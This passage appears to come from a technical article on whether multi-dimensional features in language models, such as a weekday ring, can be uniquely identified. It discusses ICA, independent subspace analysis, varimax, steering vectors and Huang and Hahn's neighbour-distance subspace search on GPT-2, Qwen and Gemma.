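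Real text is only approximately symmetric, and PCA always returns some pair of axes. When the two eigenvalues are nearly equal, tiny irregularities in the data determine which pair. For example, if both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is a nonzero ε, the principal axes lie at 45 degrees to the coordinate axes, however small ε is. If the covariance is zero and one variance is 1 + ε, the principal axes are the coordinate axes themselves.

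### What survives a change of axes

| Property | After any invertible map | After a rotation or reflection |
|---|---|---|
| The subspace and its dimension | Same | Same |
| What a linear classifier can read from the whole subspace | Same | Same |
| Order of the days around the ring | Same, but may run backwards | Same, but may run backwards |
| Shape of the point cloud | May be stretched or sheared | Same, but may be turned or mirrored |
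| Distances, lengths and angles between points | Change | Same |
| The value on one axis, its sign and its meaning | Change | Change |

Distances are defined only once we choose a metric, the rule for measuring them. We could use ordinary distance between raw activations, or distance after whitening, which measures a step relative to the typical variation in that direction. Whitening removes the stretch from the ellipse, but the result depends on the dataset. For example, whitening on a corpus that mentions Monday unusually often changes the distances between all the days.

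### What could fix the axes

Psychologists argued about this problem for decades, as Rohe and Zeng (2020) recount in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed in the first half of the twentieth century, might reduce students' answers on an exam to two factors, such as linguistic and mathematical ability. Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that if the factors are Gaussian, every rotation fits the data equally well, but in practice rotating the factors often made them easier to interpret.

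The most popular method, varimax, chooses the rotation that maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the coordinates, minus a correction term that is constant for PCA output. This favours coordinates with a few large values and many near zero. Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax recovers the true factors if they are independent and have higher kurtosis than a Gaussian. Any factor that is zero more than five-sixths of the time meets the kurtosis condition, so sparsity can determine the axes. When they applied PCA to 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the plots showed streaks radiating from the centre, and varimax aligned the axes with them.

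Inside an irreducible subspace, the coordinates aren't independent, so this guarantee doesn't apply. Varimax also gives the weekday ring the same score at every angle because it uses only fourth powers.

Even when one criterion determines the axes, another may give different ones. For the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) from the earlier example, ICA gives the diagonals, where the coordinates are independent. Varimax gives the axes through the points, where the two coordinates are never both nonzero and the mean sum of fourth powers is 1, compared with 1/2 on the diagonals. Both descriptions of the data are correct. Either property would make the feature reducible under Engels and colleagues' definition, but the definition doesn't determine which pair of axes to prefer.

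Three other kinds of information might fix the axes:

- **Non-negativity.** If the data fill the positive quadrant right up to both edges, any small rotation of the axes makes some coordinates negative, so the axes are fixed. A ring centred on zero has negative values along every axis, so no pair of axes meets the requirement. (An SAE with a non-negative code has to use more than two directions to cover such a plane.)
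- **Asymmetry.** Rohe and Zeng fix the arbitrary sign of each factor by making its third moment positive. For the ideal ring, the third moment is zero along every axis. Unequal frequencies would break the symmetry, but the axes would then reflect how often the corpus mentions each day.
- **Labels.** Engels and colleagues number the days α = 0 to 6 and train a linear probe to map activations to (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). The first axis then points at whichever day has the number zero. Starting the numbering a day later rotates the probe by 51 degrees and leaves its error unchanged.

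The ideal ring still has seven preferred directions, one for each day, but a distribution with full rotational symmetry has none. Its density depends only on the distance from the centre, so p(s) = g(‖s‖), and Qs has the same distribution as s for every rotation Q. Any score calculated from the distribution, whether it measures sparsity, skewness or negative values, is therefore the same for every rotation, and more data don't help to choose between them. A label helps only if it adds directional information, for example by marking one point as Monday. Labels for the distance from the centre or the number of days between two inputs leave every rotation possible.

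The Gaussian is the only rotationally symmetric distribution whose coordinates are independent, by a theorem of Maxwell's that Rohe and Zeng use. Any other rotationally symmetric group is therefore irreducible, so the ISA theorem identifies its subspace even though the axes inside it are completely undetermined.

### The length of the projection as a feature

If we can't interpret single coordinates, we can use a quantity that doesn't depend on them. Hyvärinen and Hoyer, in *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, use the length of the data's projection onto the subspace. For whitened data x and perpendicular unit vectors w₁, …, w_d that span the subspace, this is

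u = √((w₁ᵀx)² + … + (w_dᵀx)²)

A rotation or reflection inside the subspace changes the individual terms but not their sum. Hyvärinen and Hoyer also assume that the density inside each subspace depends only on u, so their model does not favor any axes within a subspace. Fitting it means finding subspaces for which the lengths of the data's projections are as sparse as possible.

They applied the model to 16 × 16 pixel patches from wildlife photographs, reduced to 160 dimensions, and looked for 40 four-dimensional subspaces. The four filters in a subspace detected stripes of similar orientation and width in nearby places, but with the light and dark bands in different positions. The length u therefore measures how strongly a patch contains stripes of that kind, almost regardless of the bands' exact positions. Complex cells in the primary visual cortex respond similarly. The length is a useful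 feature here because one may want to ignore the position of the bands.

Even when the subspaces are identifiable, an algorithm may fail to find them. In *FastISA*, Hyvärinen and Köster tested their algorithm on rotationally symmetric groups of four sources, each made by multiplying four Gaussian variables by one shared random factor. From random starting points, the algorithm always got stuck in a local minimum. When they started it near the true solution, it reached that solution in 6 of 15 trials.

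All seven weekdays have the same length, or radius, on the ideal ring, so the radius can show that a day is present, but the angle is needed to tell which one. When Engels and colleagues moved the weekday representation in Mistral 7B over a grid of radii and angles, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. The radius may carry other information. Engels and colleagues interpret it as an intensity in GPT-2, and in Llama-3.1-8B it seems to reflect certainty. Gupta and colleagues compared prompts that commit to one day with prompts that divide the probability evenly between two. The radius was 21 to 27% smaller with the even split, while the angle stayed about as close to one of the two days as it was with the prompts that commit to one day.

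Measuring a radius also requires choosing a centre. ISA assumes data with mean zero, but Gupta and colleagues found that the preceding text shifts the whole ring. In web text, activations for the same weekday had a typical spread of 0.65 ring radii, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. When they substituted each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracted the excerpt's average, the spread fell to 0.23. With a single fixed centre, much of the variation in radius would therefore come from the context rather than from the strength of the weekday feature.

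### Labelling and steering along one axis

Suppose a researcher finds an axis on which Monday has the value 1 and labels it "Monday". On the same axis, Tuesday and Sunday are at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90. Another researcher may choose the axis midway between Saturday and Sunday and label it "weekend". On that axis, Saturday and Sunday are at 0.90, Friday and Monday at 0.22, Tuesday and Thursday at −0.62, and Wednesday at −1. Both labels look sensible and both axes lie in the same plane, but the ring gives no reason to treat either axis as a separate feature of the model. The data can support the claim that the plane contains the day of the week, but more evidence is needed to claim that an axis means "weekend".

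Steering means adding a vector to the activation to change the model's behaviour. If we add the Monday vector to an activation in the ideal ring, the effect depends on the starting day:

- From Monday, the length doubles and the angle doesn't change.
- From Wednesday, the result points at Tuesday.
- From Thursday, it points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, with less than half the original length.

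Moving every day forward by one takes a 51-degree rotation of the plane, because no single vector works for all the days. The researcher also has to know whether the days run clockwise or counterclockwise. Turning one known day into another doesn't require axes. Gupta and colleagues do this by subtracting the starting day's average activation and adding the target day's.

Successful steering doesn't show that an axis is special either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if a direction has no effect on later layers, adding it to a steering vector doesn't change the output, so to a first approximation many different vectors produce the same behaviour. In two models, they derived two steering vectors for each of five traits, such as formality, one from the average difference between contrasting prompts and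 one from the first principal component. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so they often pointed in very different directions, yet in eight of ten cases their effects differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations. This evidence is weaker than the mathematical argument, because the effects would also be similar if neither vector changed the trait much.

The model's later layers might still respond differently to different directions in the plane. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to the activation at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B affect layer 28. The effect was weakest around the seven weekdays and stronger between them, so moving steadily around the ring changed the output in steps. The low-sensitivity regions extended outwards from the ring like spokes. These spokes break the rotational symmetry, but they pick out seven directions in a plane that needs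 only two axes.

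## What happens when the features are not independent?

The ISA theorem requires exact independence between feature groups, which features of real text can hardly satisfy. For example, a sentence about a football match is likely to mention a team, and a word used as a verb is not also used as a noun. If such dependencies connect every feature to every other, exact ISA returns the whole activation space as one group.

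Word embeddings give direct evidence that the components ICA finds can be dependent. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) examines the ICA components of 300-dimensional word embeddings. If two components Sᵢ and Sⱼ have unit variance and are independent, the average of Sᵢ²Sⱼ² is 1. The components were uncorrelated, but for many pairs this average differed from 1, by varying amounts. *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* (2015) describes ICA components as "often not independent at all".

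### Correlation, hierarchy, exclusion and topics

Whitening removes correlation, but this can change which features we find. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂ of equal length, and the second feature partly follows the first, so that s₂ = ρs₁ + e, where e is independent of s₁. The activation is

x = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ = (a₁ + ρa₂)s₁ + a₂e

If s₁ and e are not Gaussian, ICA returns them as the two sources. It assigns s₁ the direction a₁ + ρa₂, which for ρ = 0.5 is 27 degrees away from a₁. This answer is unique, but it isn't the original pair of features. We also can't measure the original correlation afterwards, because ordinary ICA makes its components uncorrelated by construction. *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* therefore includes the correlations in the model and estimates them together with the components.

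A parent concept and its child depend on each other in a different way. Let p be 1 when a text position concerns an animal and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 when it concerns a dog and 0 otherwise. The pair (p, c) can be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1), but never (0, 1). Two independent binary features would produce four points, and no linear map turns three points into four. ISA therefore puts the parent and child into one irreducible plane.

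Two mutually exclusive features also produce three points: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In fact, we can rewrite the parent and child as an exclusive pair:

a_p p + a_c c = a_p(p − c) + (a_p + a_c)c

One description of the network has a direction for "animal" and an additional one for "dog", while another has a direction for "animal other than a dog" and a separate one for "dog". Both produce exactly the same activations, so we can't tell from the activations whether the network represents a hierarchy or a choice between alternatives.

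Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusion is pervasive in language models. If the previous token is "the", for example, it can't be any other token. They trained a toy network to store two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The network stored the groups in perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces. ISA should find these subspaces, but the two groups were independent by design. Exclusion creates very little dependence between rare features. Two exclusive features that are each active at 2% of positions share only 0.0006 bits of mutual information.

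Topics can create much stronger dependence. Suppose a tenth of all text is about football, and two features are each active at half of the positions in that text and nowhere else. If they are independent within football text, their correlation over all text is 0.47. If the feature directions are the same in every topic, a researcher could run ISA on one topic at a time and check whether it finds the same subspaces each time. This would help only with dependence that the topic explains, and not with dependence that holds within every topic, such as that between a feature for dogs and a feature for animals.

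Co-occurrence also matters for SAEs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) attributes high co-occurrence to highly correlated concepts and to mixtures of concepts. It gives a critical level of co-occurrence below which its SAE training algorithm can recover all the features.

### A shared scale

Some dependence is invisible to correlation. Let η₁ and η₂ be independent standard Gaussian variables, and multiply both by a common factor τ that is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The sources are s₁ = τη₁ and s₂ = τη₂. Because the fourth moment of a standard Gaussian is 3,

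- E[s₁s₂] = E[τ²] · E[η₁] · E[η₂] = 0, so the sources are uncorrelated;
- E[s₁²] = E[s₂²] = E[τ²] = (1 + 9)/2 = 5;
- E[s₁²s₂²] = E[τ⁴] = (1 + 81)/2 = 41, so the covariance of the squares is 41 − 25 = 16;
- E[s₁⁴] = 3 · 41 = 123, so the variance of each square is 123 − 25 = 98.

The squares therefore have a correlation of 16/98, or about 0.16. If s₁ is 6, the common factor is almost certainly 3, so s₂² averages 9. If s₁ is 0, the factor is 1 with probability 3/4, so s₂² averages 3. The sign of s₂ is unpredictable in both cases.

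Whitening doesn't help, because the sources are already uncorrelated and have equal variance. The pair's density is non-Gaussian and depends only on the distance from the origin, so by Maxwell's theorem exact ISA merges the two sources into one plane with no preferred axes. If a hundred Gaussian sources shared the same factor, ISA would merge them into a single 100-dimensional group.

A shared factor can also be a switch with values 0 and 1. Suppose a model represents latitude and longitude only when the text mentions a place, which happens at 1% of positions. Even if the two coordinates are independent Gaussians at those positions, their squares have a correlation of 0.33 across all positions, because both coordinates are zero everywhere else. Latitude and longitude then form a single irreducible feature for ISA.

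### Activations of fixed length

Researchers often rescale activations to a fixed length before analysing them. Engels and colleagues, for example, rescaled each Mistral 7B activation to length 64 before passing it to their SAEs. Most transformers apply a similar normalisation internally.

Suppose the activation space splits into k perpendicular blocks, and let Nᵢ be the squared length of the activation's projection onto block i. By Pythagoras's theorem,

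N₁ + N₂ + … + N_k = constant

If the blocks are independent, the variance of the sum of the Nᵢ equals the sum of their variances. The sum is constant, so its variance is zero, and since variances can't be negative, every Nᵢ must be constant. A one-dimensional feature could then take only two values, a and −a, and a two-dimensional feature would have to stay on a circle of fixed radius. Any feature that is sometimes absent or varies in strength would violate independence. A similar restriction applies when the blocks aren't perpendicular. If their contributions have mean zero, averaging over the other blocks removes the cross terms, so each block's squared length must again be constant.

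Exact ISA can therefore split normalised activations only into blocks where the component's length is constant across activations. If no smaller block has this property, ISA returns the whole space.

Normalisation alone rules out exact independence, but the dependence it creates may be small. If all k blocks have equally variable squared lengths, the average correlation between two of these squared lengths is −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two blocks but only −0.01 for 101. An approximate split may therefore still be useful. A strong shared scale is more serious because its effect on each pair doesn't shrink as the number of features grows.

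### How Engels and colleagues test for irreducible features

Because real features rarely meet an exact criterion, Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility. In their exact definition, a rotation R and a shift c divide the coordinates of a feature f into two parts, Rf + c = (a, b). The feature is reducible if some choice makes its distribution p either

- **separable**, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so that the parts are independent; or
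- **a mixture**, in which a fixed share of the data lies exactly where b = 0 and the rest lies elsewhere.

All these probabilities are conditional on the feature being active. Taken literally, the second condition makes even the ideal weekday ring reducible, because a line through any two of the seven points contains two sevenths of the data. A little noise around each point would make the ring irreducible again, so a graded measure is more useful than a yes-or-no test.

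The separability index S(f) is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of the data that fits into a narrow band:

M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε · √E[(v·f + c)²])

An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. For the ideal ring, S is 1.95 bits, and M is 2/7 for ε = 0.1.

To apply the test to GPT-2, Engels and colleagues grouped about 25,000 SAE atoms from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters of similar directions. They reconstructed the activations from each cluster alone and projected them onto up to four planes, each spanned by two consecutive principal components. In each plane they tried 1,000 rotation angles, estimated mutual information by counting points in a 40 × 40 grid, and found the best band by gradient descent. They then averaged each index over the planes and ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M).

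| Cluster | Rank by S × (1 − M) | Rank by the alternative method |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 9 | 8 |
| Months | 28 | 105 |
| Years of the 20th century | 15 | 12 |

The alternative method ranks the clusters by each index separately and then combines the two rankings. All three circles rank in the top 3% under the first method, which is good evidence that the indices detect real structure. But the months cluster falls to 105th under the alternative method, so a cluster's rank can depend heavily on how one combines the scores.

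A high rank isn't enough to identify a meaningful feature either. Engels and colleagues looked through about 500 of the clusters by hand, and these circles were the most interesting structures they found. They don't know whether they failed to interpret other features, whether most multi-dimensional features need more than two dimensions, or whether there are few multi-dimensional features.

The grid also overestimates mutual information when data are scarce. For 10,000 points spread evenly over two independent coordinates, the estimate would be about 0.1 bits instead of zero. Rarely active clusters may therefore seem less separable than they are.

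The mixture index also depends on whether any activations lie between the points of a ring. Engels and colleagues found that, in layer 30 of Mistral 7B, "very early" moved a weekday's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. If such intermediate points are common in real text, they lower the mixture index. Gupta and colleagues measured much smaller shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, which would leave the ring closer to seven separate points.

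### Two meanings of "irreducible"

The definitions of Theis and of Engels and colleagues can give opposite answers.

Theis allows any invertible change of coordinates, while Engels and colleagues allow only rotations and shifts. Suppose two independent uniform sources are mixed so that the data fill a parallelogram. Theis would count two features, because an invertible change of coordinates can turn the parallelogram back into a rectangle. No rotation can do this, so Engels and colleagues would count one irreducible feature. Their separability test doesn't whiten the data first, so it would have this problem with any independent features whose directions aren't perpendicular.

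Dog breeds give the opposite result. If each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time, Engels and colleagues classify the breed feature as a mixture, which makes it reducible. Under Theis's definition, three or more breeds form an irreducible group, because they lie at the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and independent coordinates would require a grid. Huang and Hahn suggest that each of their groups of mutually exclusive features can count as one irreducible feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues. This fits the informal idea of dependence within groups and independence between them, but the mixture condition makes such a group reducible.

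The definitions also use different data. Engels and colleagues look only at inputs where the feature is active, so latitude and longitude are separable if they are independent across inputs that mention a place. Theis's definition applies to the whole distribution, including the positions where both are zero, so it merges them.

A cluster that scores well on the two indices may therefore not be a block that ISA would find, and Theis's theorem doesn't guarantee that it is unique. Engels and colleagues prove that exponentially many nearly perpendicular subspaces can fit into an activation space, so a network has room for such features. But their version of the superposition hypothesis assumes that different irreducible features are independent, and shared scales and topics give reason to doubt that assumption.

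### What weaker assumptions can still identify

Some uniqueness proofs don't need full independence. A source s₁ is mean independent of s₂ if knowing s₂ doesn't change the average of s₁, although it may change its spread. The two sources with a shared scale are mean independent of each other, so E[s₁s₂³] = 0 and E[s₂s₁³] = 0.

For two sources, these two equations are often enough. Suppose both have unit variance, and let u₁ and u₂ be the coordinates after a rotation by θ. Multiplying out the fourth moments gives

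E[u₁u₂³] + E[u₁³u₂] = (E[s₂⁴] − E[s₁⁴]) sin θ cos θ

If u₁ and u₂ are also mean independent of each other, the left side of the equation is zero. When the sources have different fourth moments, θ must then be a multiple of 90 degrees, so the rotation only reorders the sources or changes their signs. In the Gaussian example, the fourth moments are equal, so the equation doesn't restrict θ.

Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, prove a general version for any number of sources. When the sources share a scale, so that s = τη with independent ηᵢ, the directions are identifiable if all the ηᵢ have different fourth moments or if at most one source has a third moment of zero. For example, if η₁ is uniform and η₂ has a sharply peaked Laplace distribution, their fourth moments are 1.8 and 6, so we can recover both directions despite the shared scale. ISA would still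 detect dependence between the two sources. A plane of dependent sources can therefore have identifiable axes if we assume mean independence.

Ribot and colleagues show that mean independence between every pair of sources is enough to identify the mixing matrix for sufficiently general distributions. This is close to the weakest such assumption, because if even one source is not mean independent of another, several mixing matrices generally fit the cumulants of any given order. In their simulations, methods that enforced full independence could give worse estimates than a method that assumed only pairwise mean independence.

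The result also covers topographic ICA, which arranges the sources on a map where neighbours share scales and distant sources stay nearly independent. This model can identify individual directions and show which ones vary in strength together. But the map has no sharp boundaries between groups, so a researcher who wants separate subspaces still has to decide where to divide it.

Mean independence is a natural assumption for sources that are equally likely to be positive or negative, but many proposed features of language models are either absent or present with a positive strength. If two such features exclude each other, the average of one falls to zero when the other is present. The presence of a child concept raises the average of its parent, and a shared topic raises the averages of all its features. With positive features, even a shared scale causes ordinary correlation. For example,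 if η₁ and η₂ are independent exponential variables with mean 1, multiplying both by the same factor, either 1 or 3 with equal probability, gives them a correlation of 1/6. The weaker theorems exclude all these cases.

They also concern one-dimensional sources. Garrote-López and Stephenson study groups of sources, and ask whether a block-diagonal cumulant tensor can replace full independence between the groups. This would relax the assumption, but the entries linking different groups would still have to be exactly zero.

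Another approach uses additional information about each input. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) divides the sources into an independent part and a part whose distribution changes with an observed variable, such as a class label. The sources in the changing part may depend on each other in any way. If the variable has at least one more value than the changing part has dimensions, and its values affect the sources in sufficiently different ways, the changing part is identifiable as a whole. For text, the observed variable could be the topic. Identifying a changing part with ten dimensions would then require at least eleven topics, and the topic could not affect the remaining sources.

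### Nearly independent features

To guarantee that nearly independent features lead to nearly correct subspaces, a robust version of the ISA theorem would have to bound the angle between the estimated and true subspaces in terms of the dependence between the true groups. No such theorem seems to exist for ISA. *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis* (2014) studies how hard estimation becomes when sources are nearly Gaussian, but it still assumes they are independent. *A Robustness Analysis of Blind Source Separation* (2023) does define robustness, but for ICA with signals that vary over time.

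Any such bound would have to depend on how far the sources are from Gaussian. For two independent uniform sources, rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises the total correlation from zero to 0.44 bits, so a much weaker dependence between the sources should not prevent researchers from finding the right axes. If the sources are symmetric and nearly Gaussian, with a kurtosis of only 0.1, the same rotation adds about 0.0005 bits. That is less than the mutual information between two features that are never active together and are each active at 2% of positions. A low total correlation is therefore weak evidence that a split is correct. Researchers also need to measure how quickly it rises when they rotate the subspaces into each other.

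## Does searching a language model for independent subspaces give one answer?

Even if no split of a language model's activations gives exactly independent subspaces, a researcher can look for the split with the least dependence between them. Huang and Hahn do this with neighbor distance minimization (NDM), which divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces without using labels. In GPT-2, many of these subspaces match information that other researchers had already traced through the model. But the number of subspaces changes with the settings, and Huang and Hahn don't report runs with different random seeds, so it is unknown whether NDM would find the same subspaces each time.

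### How the method works

NDM multiplies each activation by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates and possibly reflects the space. It then cuts the new coordinates into S blocks, whose sizes d₁, …, d_S add up to the dimension of the activation. Let hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ be block s of the nth rotated activation. For every activation and every block, NDM finds the other activation n* that is closest within that block. Gradient descent then adjusts R to minimise

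(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − hₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖

The idea comes from mutually exclusive features. Suppose three feature directions lie in a horizontal plane and two lie along the vertical axis, and at most one feature from each group is active at a time. When projected onto the horizontal plane, every activation lies on one of three lines and has close neighbours. When projected onto a vertical plane, which mixes the two groups, the activations spread over the whole plane and their neighbours are further away.

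Huang and Hahn also justify the objective by total correlation. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, explain how to estimate the entropy of a d-dimensional block from neighbour distances:

H ≈ d · (mean of log ε) + constant

where ε is twice the distance to the nearest neighbour. Because R only rotates or reflects the space, lowering the blocks' entropies lowers their total correlation.

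NDM omits the factor d and also the logarithm, which didn't help in preliminary experiments. Without the logarithm, mean distances correspond to a different family of measures, the Rényi entropies. *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs* (2010) estimates these entropies from such distances. A sum of Rényi entropies isn't guaranteed to be smallest when the blocks are independent.

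The omissions also change how much each block contributes to the objective. If all distances in a block shrink by 1%, total correlation falls in proportion to the block's dimension, but the NDM objective falls in proportion to the block's mean distance. In layer 9 of GPT-2, two of the final 32-dimensional blocks differ in variance by a factor of 16. If neighbour distances scale with the standard deviation, a 1% reduction lowers the NDM objective four times as much in the higher-variance block as in the other, while total correlation would fall by the same amount for either block.

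Gradient descent can't set the block sizes, so NDM starts with many small blocks of equal size. After some training, it estimates the mutual information between each pair of blocks with a method from Kraskov and colleagues, then divides this estimate by the pair's combined dimension. It merges pairs whose value exceeds a threshold, at most S/8 of them per round, and continues training until no pair's value exceeds the threshold.

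Earlier ISA methods used similar techniques. Póczos and Lőrincz (2005), in *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances*, used nearest-neighbour distances, and Szabó and Lőrincz (2007), in *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’*, grouped dependent components without knowing group sizes in advance.

Merging has three limitations:

- Blocks never split, so every final size is a multiple of the starting size. For GPT-2 this is 32, so a weekday plane can't have a subspace of its own.
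- The criterion compares only pairs, so it misses dependence that appears only among three or more blocks.
- The estimates may be inaccurate. Kraskov and colleagues offer two versions of their method and warn that the first can have severe systematic errors in very high dimensions. Huang and Hahn use the first, on pairs of blocks with at least 64 dimensions in total.

### Toy networks with known groups

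Huang and Hahn first tested NDM on small networks whose feature groups they had designed. The main one is the 12-dimensional network with two groups of 20 mutually exclusive features, where each group is inactive a quarter of the time. NDM started with six two-dimensional blocks and merged them into two six-dimensional subspaces, which separated the groups almost perfectly.

The network uses only five dimensions per group, so the other two dimensions are essentially empty. NDM still has to assign them to the groups, but the data don't determine which empty direction goes with which group. The two five-dimensional feature subspaces may therefore be unique even though the six-dimensional subspaces that contain them are not.

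Gradient descent often got stuck with a block that mixed features from both groups, and longer training didn't help. Huang and Hahn therefore chose two poor blocks every 3,000 steps and rotated them together at random, which made good solutions more likely. In one run, the mean neighbour distance fell from 0.011 while some blocks were still mixed to 0.004 after the groups had separated, so the correct answer scored better on the objective in this case. With 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 features in 64 dimensions, some blocks remained mixed, and the final block sizes were close to the true ones but not exact.

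All these tests used networks that store their groups in clearly perpendicular subspaces, as NDM assumes. Another toy network, in which each group was inactive 75% of the time, stored the groups less perpendicularly, presumably because features from different groups rarely interfered. A network that had to fit four groups into ten dimensions superposed two of them. Huang and Hahn don't report applying NDM to these networks.

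### Five tests on GPT-2

Nobody knows the true groups for a real language model, so Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which other researchers had worked out how GPT-2 Small passes information between its parts. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

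They tested five cases: the previous token, the position of the repeated name at two different layers, the repeated name itself, and the last two digits of the year. For each case, they chose a layer by which the model has finished moving the information into place. In the four cases from the name task, later parts of the model have not yet used the information at that layer. They then patched each subspace, replacing its part of the activation with the value from a different sentence, such as one with the names swapped, and measured how much the output changed.

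If one subspace contains the information, patching it should have a large effect and patching the others almost none. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration, and ranges from zero when all subspaces have equal effects to nearly one when a single subspace accounts for the whole effect. After looking at examples, Huang and Hahn considered values above 0.6 satisfactory. In the year test, the coefficient was 0.72. Patching one 64-dimensional subspace reduced the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, while the next largest effect was 5.4 points.

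A partition with one huge subspace could score well simply because that subspace contains almost everything. The tests therefore also use effects divided by each subspace's dimension and by its variance. NDM's headline score of 0.71 is the mean of all three versions over the five tests:

| Method | Effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
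| Clustered SAE features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PCA (better of two orderings) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The SAE comparison adapts the clustering method of Engels and colleagues to produce perpendicular subspaces. Without the two corrections, it concentrates the effects about as well as NDM on average, and better in two of the five tests. NDM's advantage is that it holds the information in fewer dimensions and with less variance.

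Huang and Hahn also looked at which inputs produce similar activations within each subspace. In layer 4, NDM found 11 subspaces. One encodes the position in the text, one the previous token, one the topic, and one whether a token has occurred before. Huang and Hahn couldn't interpret two others. The remaining five, which together take up 512 of the 768 dimensions, all encode the most recent few tokens in slightly different ways. The boundaries between these five may only be a product of the search.

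### Qwen and Gemma

The larger models are Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, for which no similarly detailed account of the processing existed. Huang and Hahn gave them prompts containing a false statement, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", and then asked them to complete the same sentence. A model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training. Qwen copied about 60% of the time.

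To disrupt recall, they took activations from a prompt in which an invented name replaced both mentions of Planck. To disrupt copying, they replaced only the first mention. In layer 11 of Qwen, patching one 256-dimensional subspace with the activations meant to disrupt recall made the model copy every time. Patching it with those meant to disrupt copying had no effect. Patching a different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. Some subspaces in layer 9 of Gemma were similarly selective.

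In the comparison partitions, which were based on the original coordinates, a random rotation and PCA, most subspaces affected both copying and recall. An arbitrary split is therefore unlikely to separate the two processes this well, although other good splits might. Huang and Hahn also caution that the subspaces they found may carry related information, such as the fact that a name occurs twice, rather than the knowledge itself.

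### What the result depends on

Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of three settings on GPT-2: the merging threshold, the number of steps between merges, and the number of activations among which NDM looks for neighbours. With the largest search (409,600 activations) and 8,000 steps between merges, the threshold had the following effect:

| Merging threshold | Subspaces in layers 4, 6, 8 and 9 | Mean Gini coefficient |
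|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0.66 |
| 0.03 | 9, 9, 9, 10 | 0.65 |
| 0.04 | 11, 11, 12, 13 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 12, 15, 14, 15 | 0.71 |

The last two rows have the same score but different numbers of subspaces, so we can't tell from the tests which partition is right. One might be a finer version of the other, but the published comparison covers only the counts and scores.

The repeated nines probably come from the limit of 100,000 training steps, which allows ten rounds of merging. If each round merges an eighth of the blocks, rounded down, ten rounds reduce the initial 24 blocks to nine. When Huang and Hahn merged every 4,000 steps instead, the same threshold of 0.02 left five or six subspaces. In these runs, the number of subspaces seems to depend on the training schedule as well as on the model.

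The 24 combinations scored between 0.52 and 0.71, with an average of 0.63. Huang and Hahn chose the best combination by its score on the same five tests. They chose the SAE for comparison in the same way, from 13 versions that scored between 0.31 and 0.56. Even NDM's average is above the best SAE score, so selection alone doesn't explain its advantage. But the final partition isn't entirely unsupervised, because Huang and Hahn used knowledge of GPT-2's circuits to choose the settings.

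Other choices matter too:

- **Text.** The best scores were 0.71 with activations from MiniPile, a diverse text collection, and 0.61 with OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data. Dependence between features varies with the text, so some change is to be expected, but a claim about "the subspaces of GPT-2" then needs to specify a corpus.
- **Distance measure.** With the largest search, cosine distance scored 0.65 to 0.68, compared with 0.71 for ordinary distance. With smaller searches, the two were about equally good.
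- **Starting block size.** Huang and Hahn call this a key setting but did not test it extensively, for lack of computing power. They normally use half the width of an attention head, one of the parts of a transformer that move information between positions.
- **Starting rotation.** R always starts as the identity matrix, so the first blocks follow the model's original coordinates. In Qwen, many of these initial blocks were already nearly independent.

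An alternative version of NDM, which starts with the whole space and repeatedly splits it, gives more direct evidence that the starting point matters. Splitting 100 dimensions into blocks of 25 and 75 is mathematically equivalent to splitting them into blocks of 75 and 25, but Huang and Hahn found that the two orders gave quite different results. In a preliminary experiment on layer 9 of GPT-2, the splitting version concentrated the year information in a subspace of 162 dimensions, while the merging version had concentrated it in a subspace of 64. The two versions also used different settings, so the method may not be the only cause of the difference.

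In the toy networks, random remixing helped the search escape from poor solutions. Huang and Hahn found no benefit from it in preliminary experiments on language models, so they left it out there. We therefore don't know whether the language-model partitions are close to optimal for the objective or the search stopped at a poor solution.

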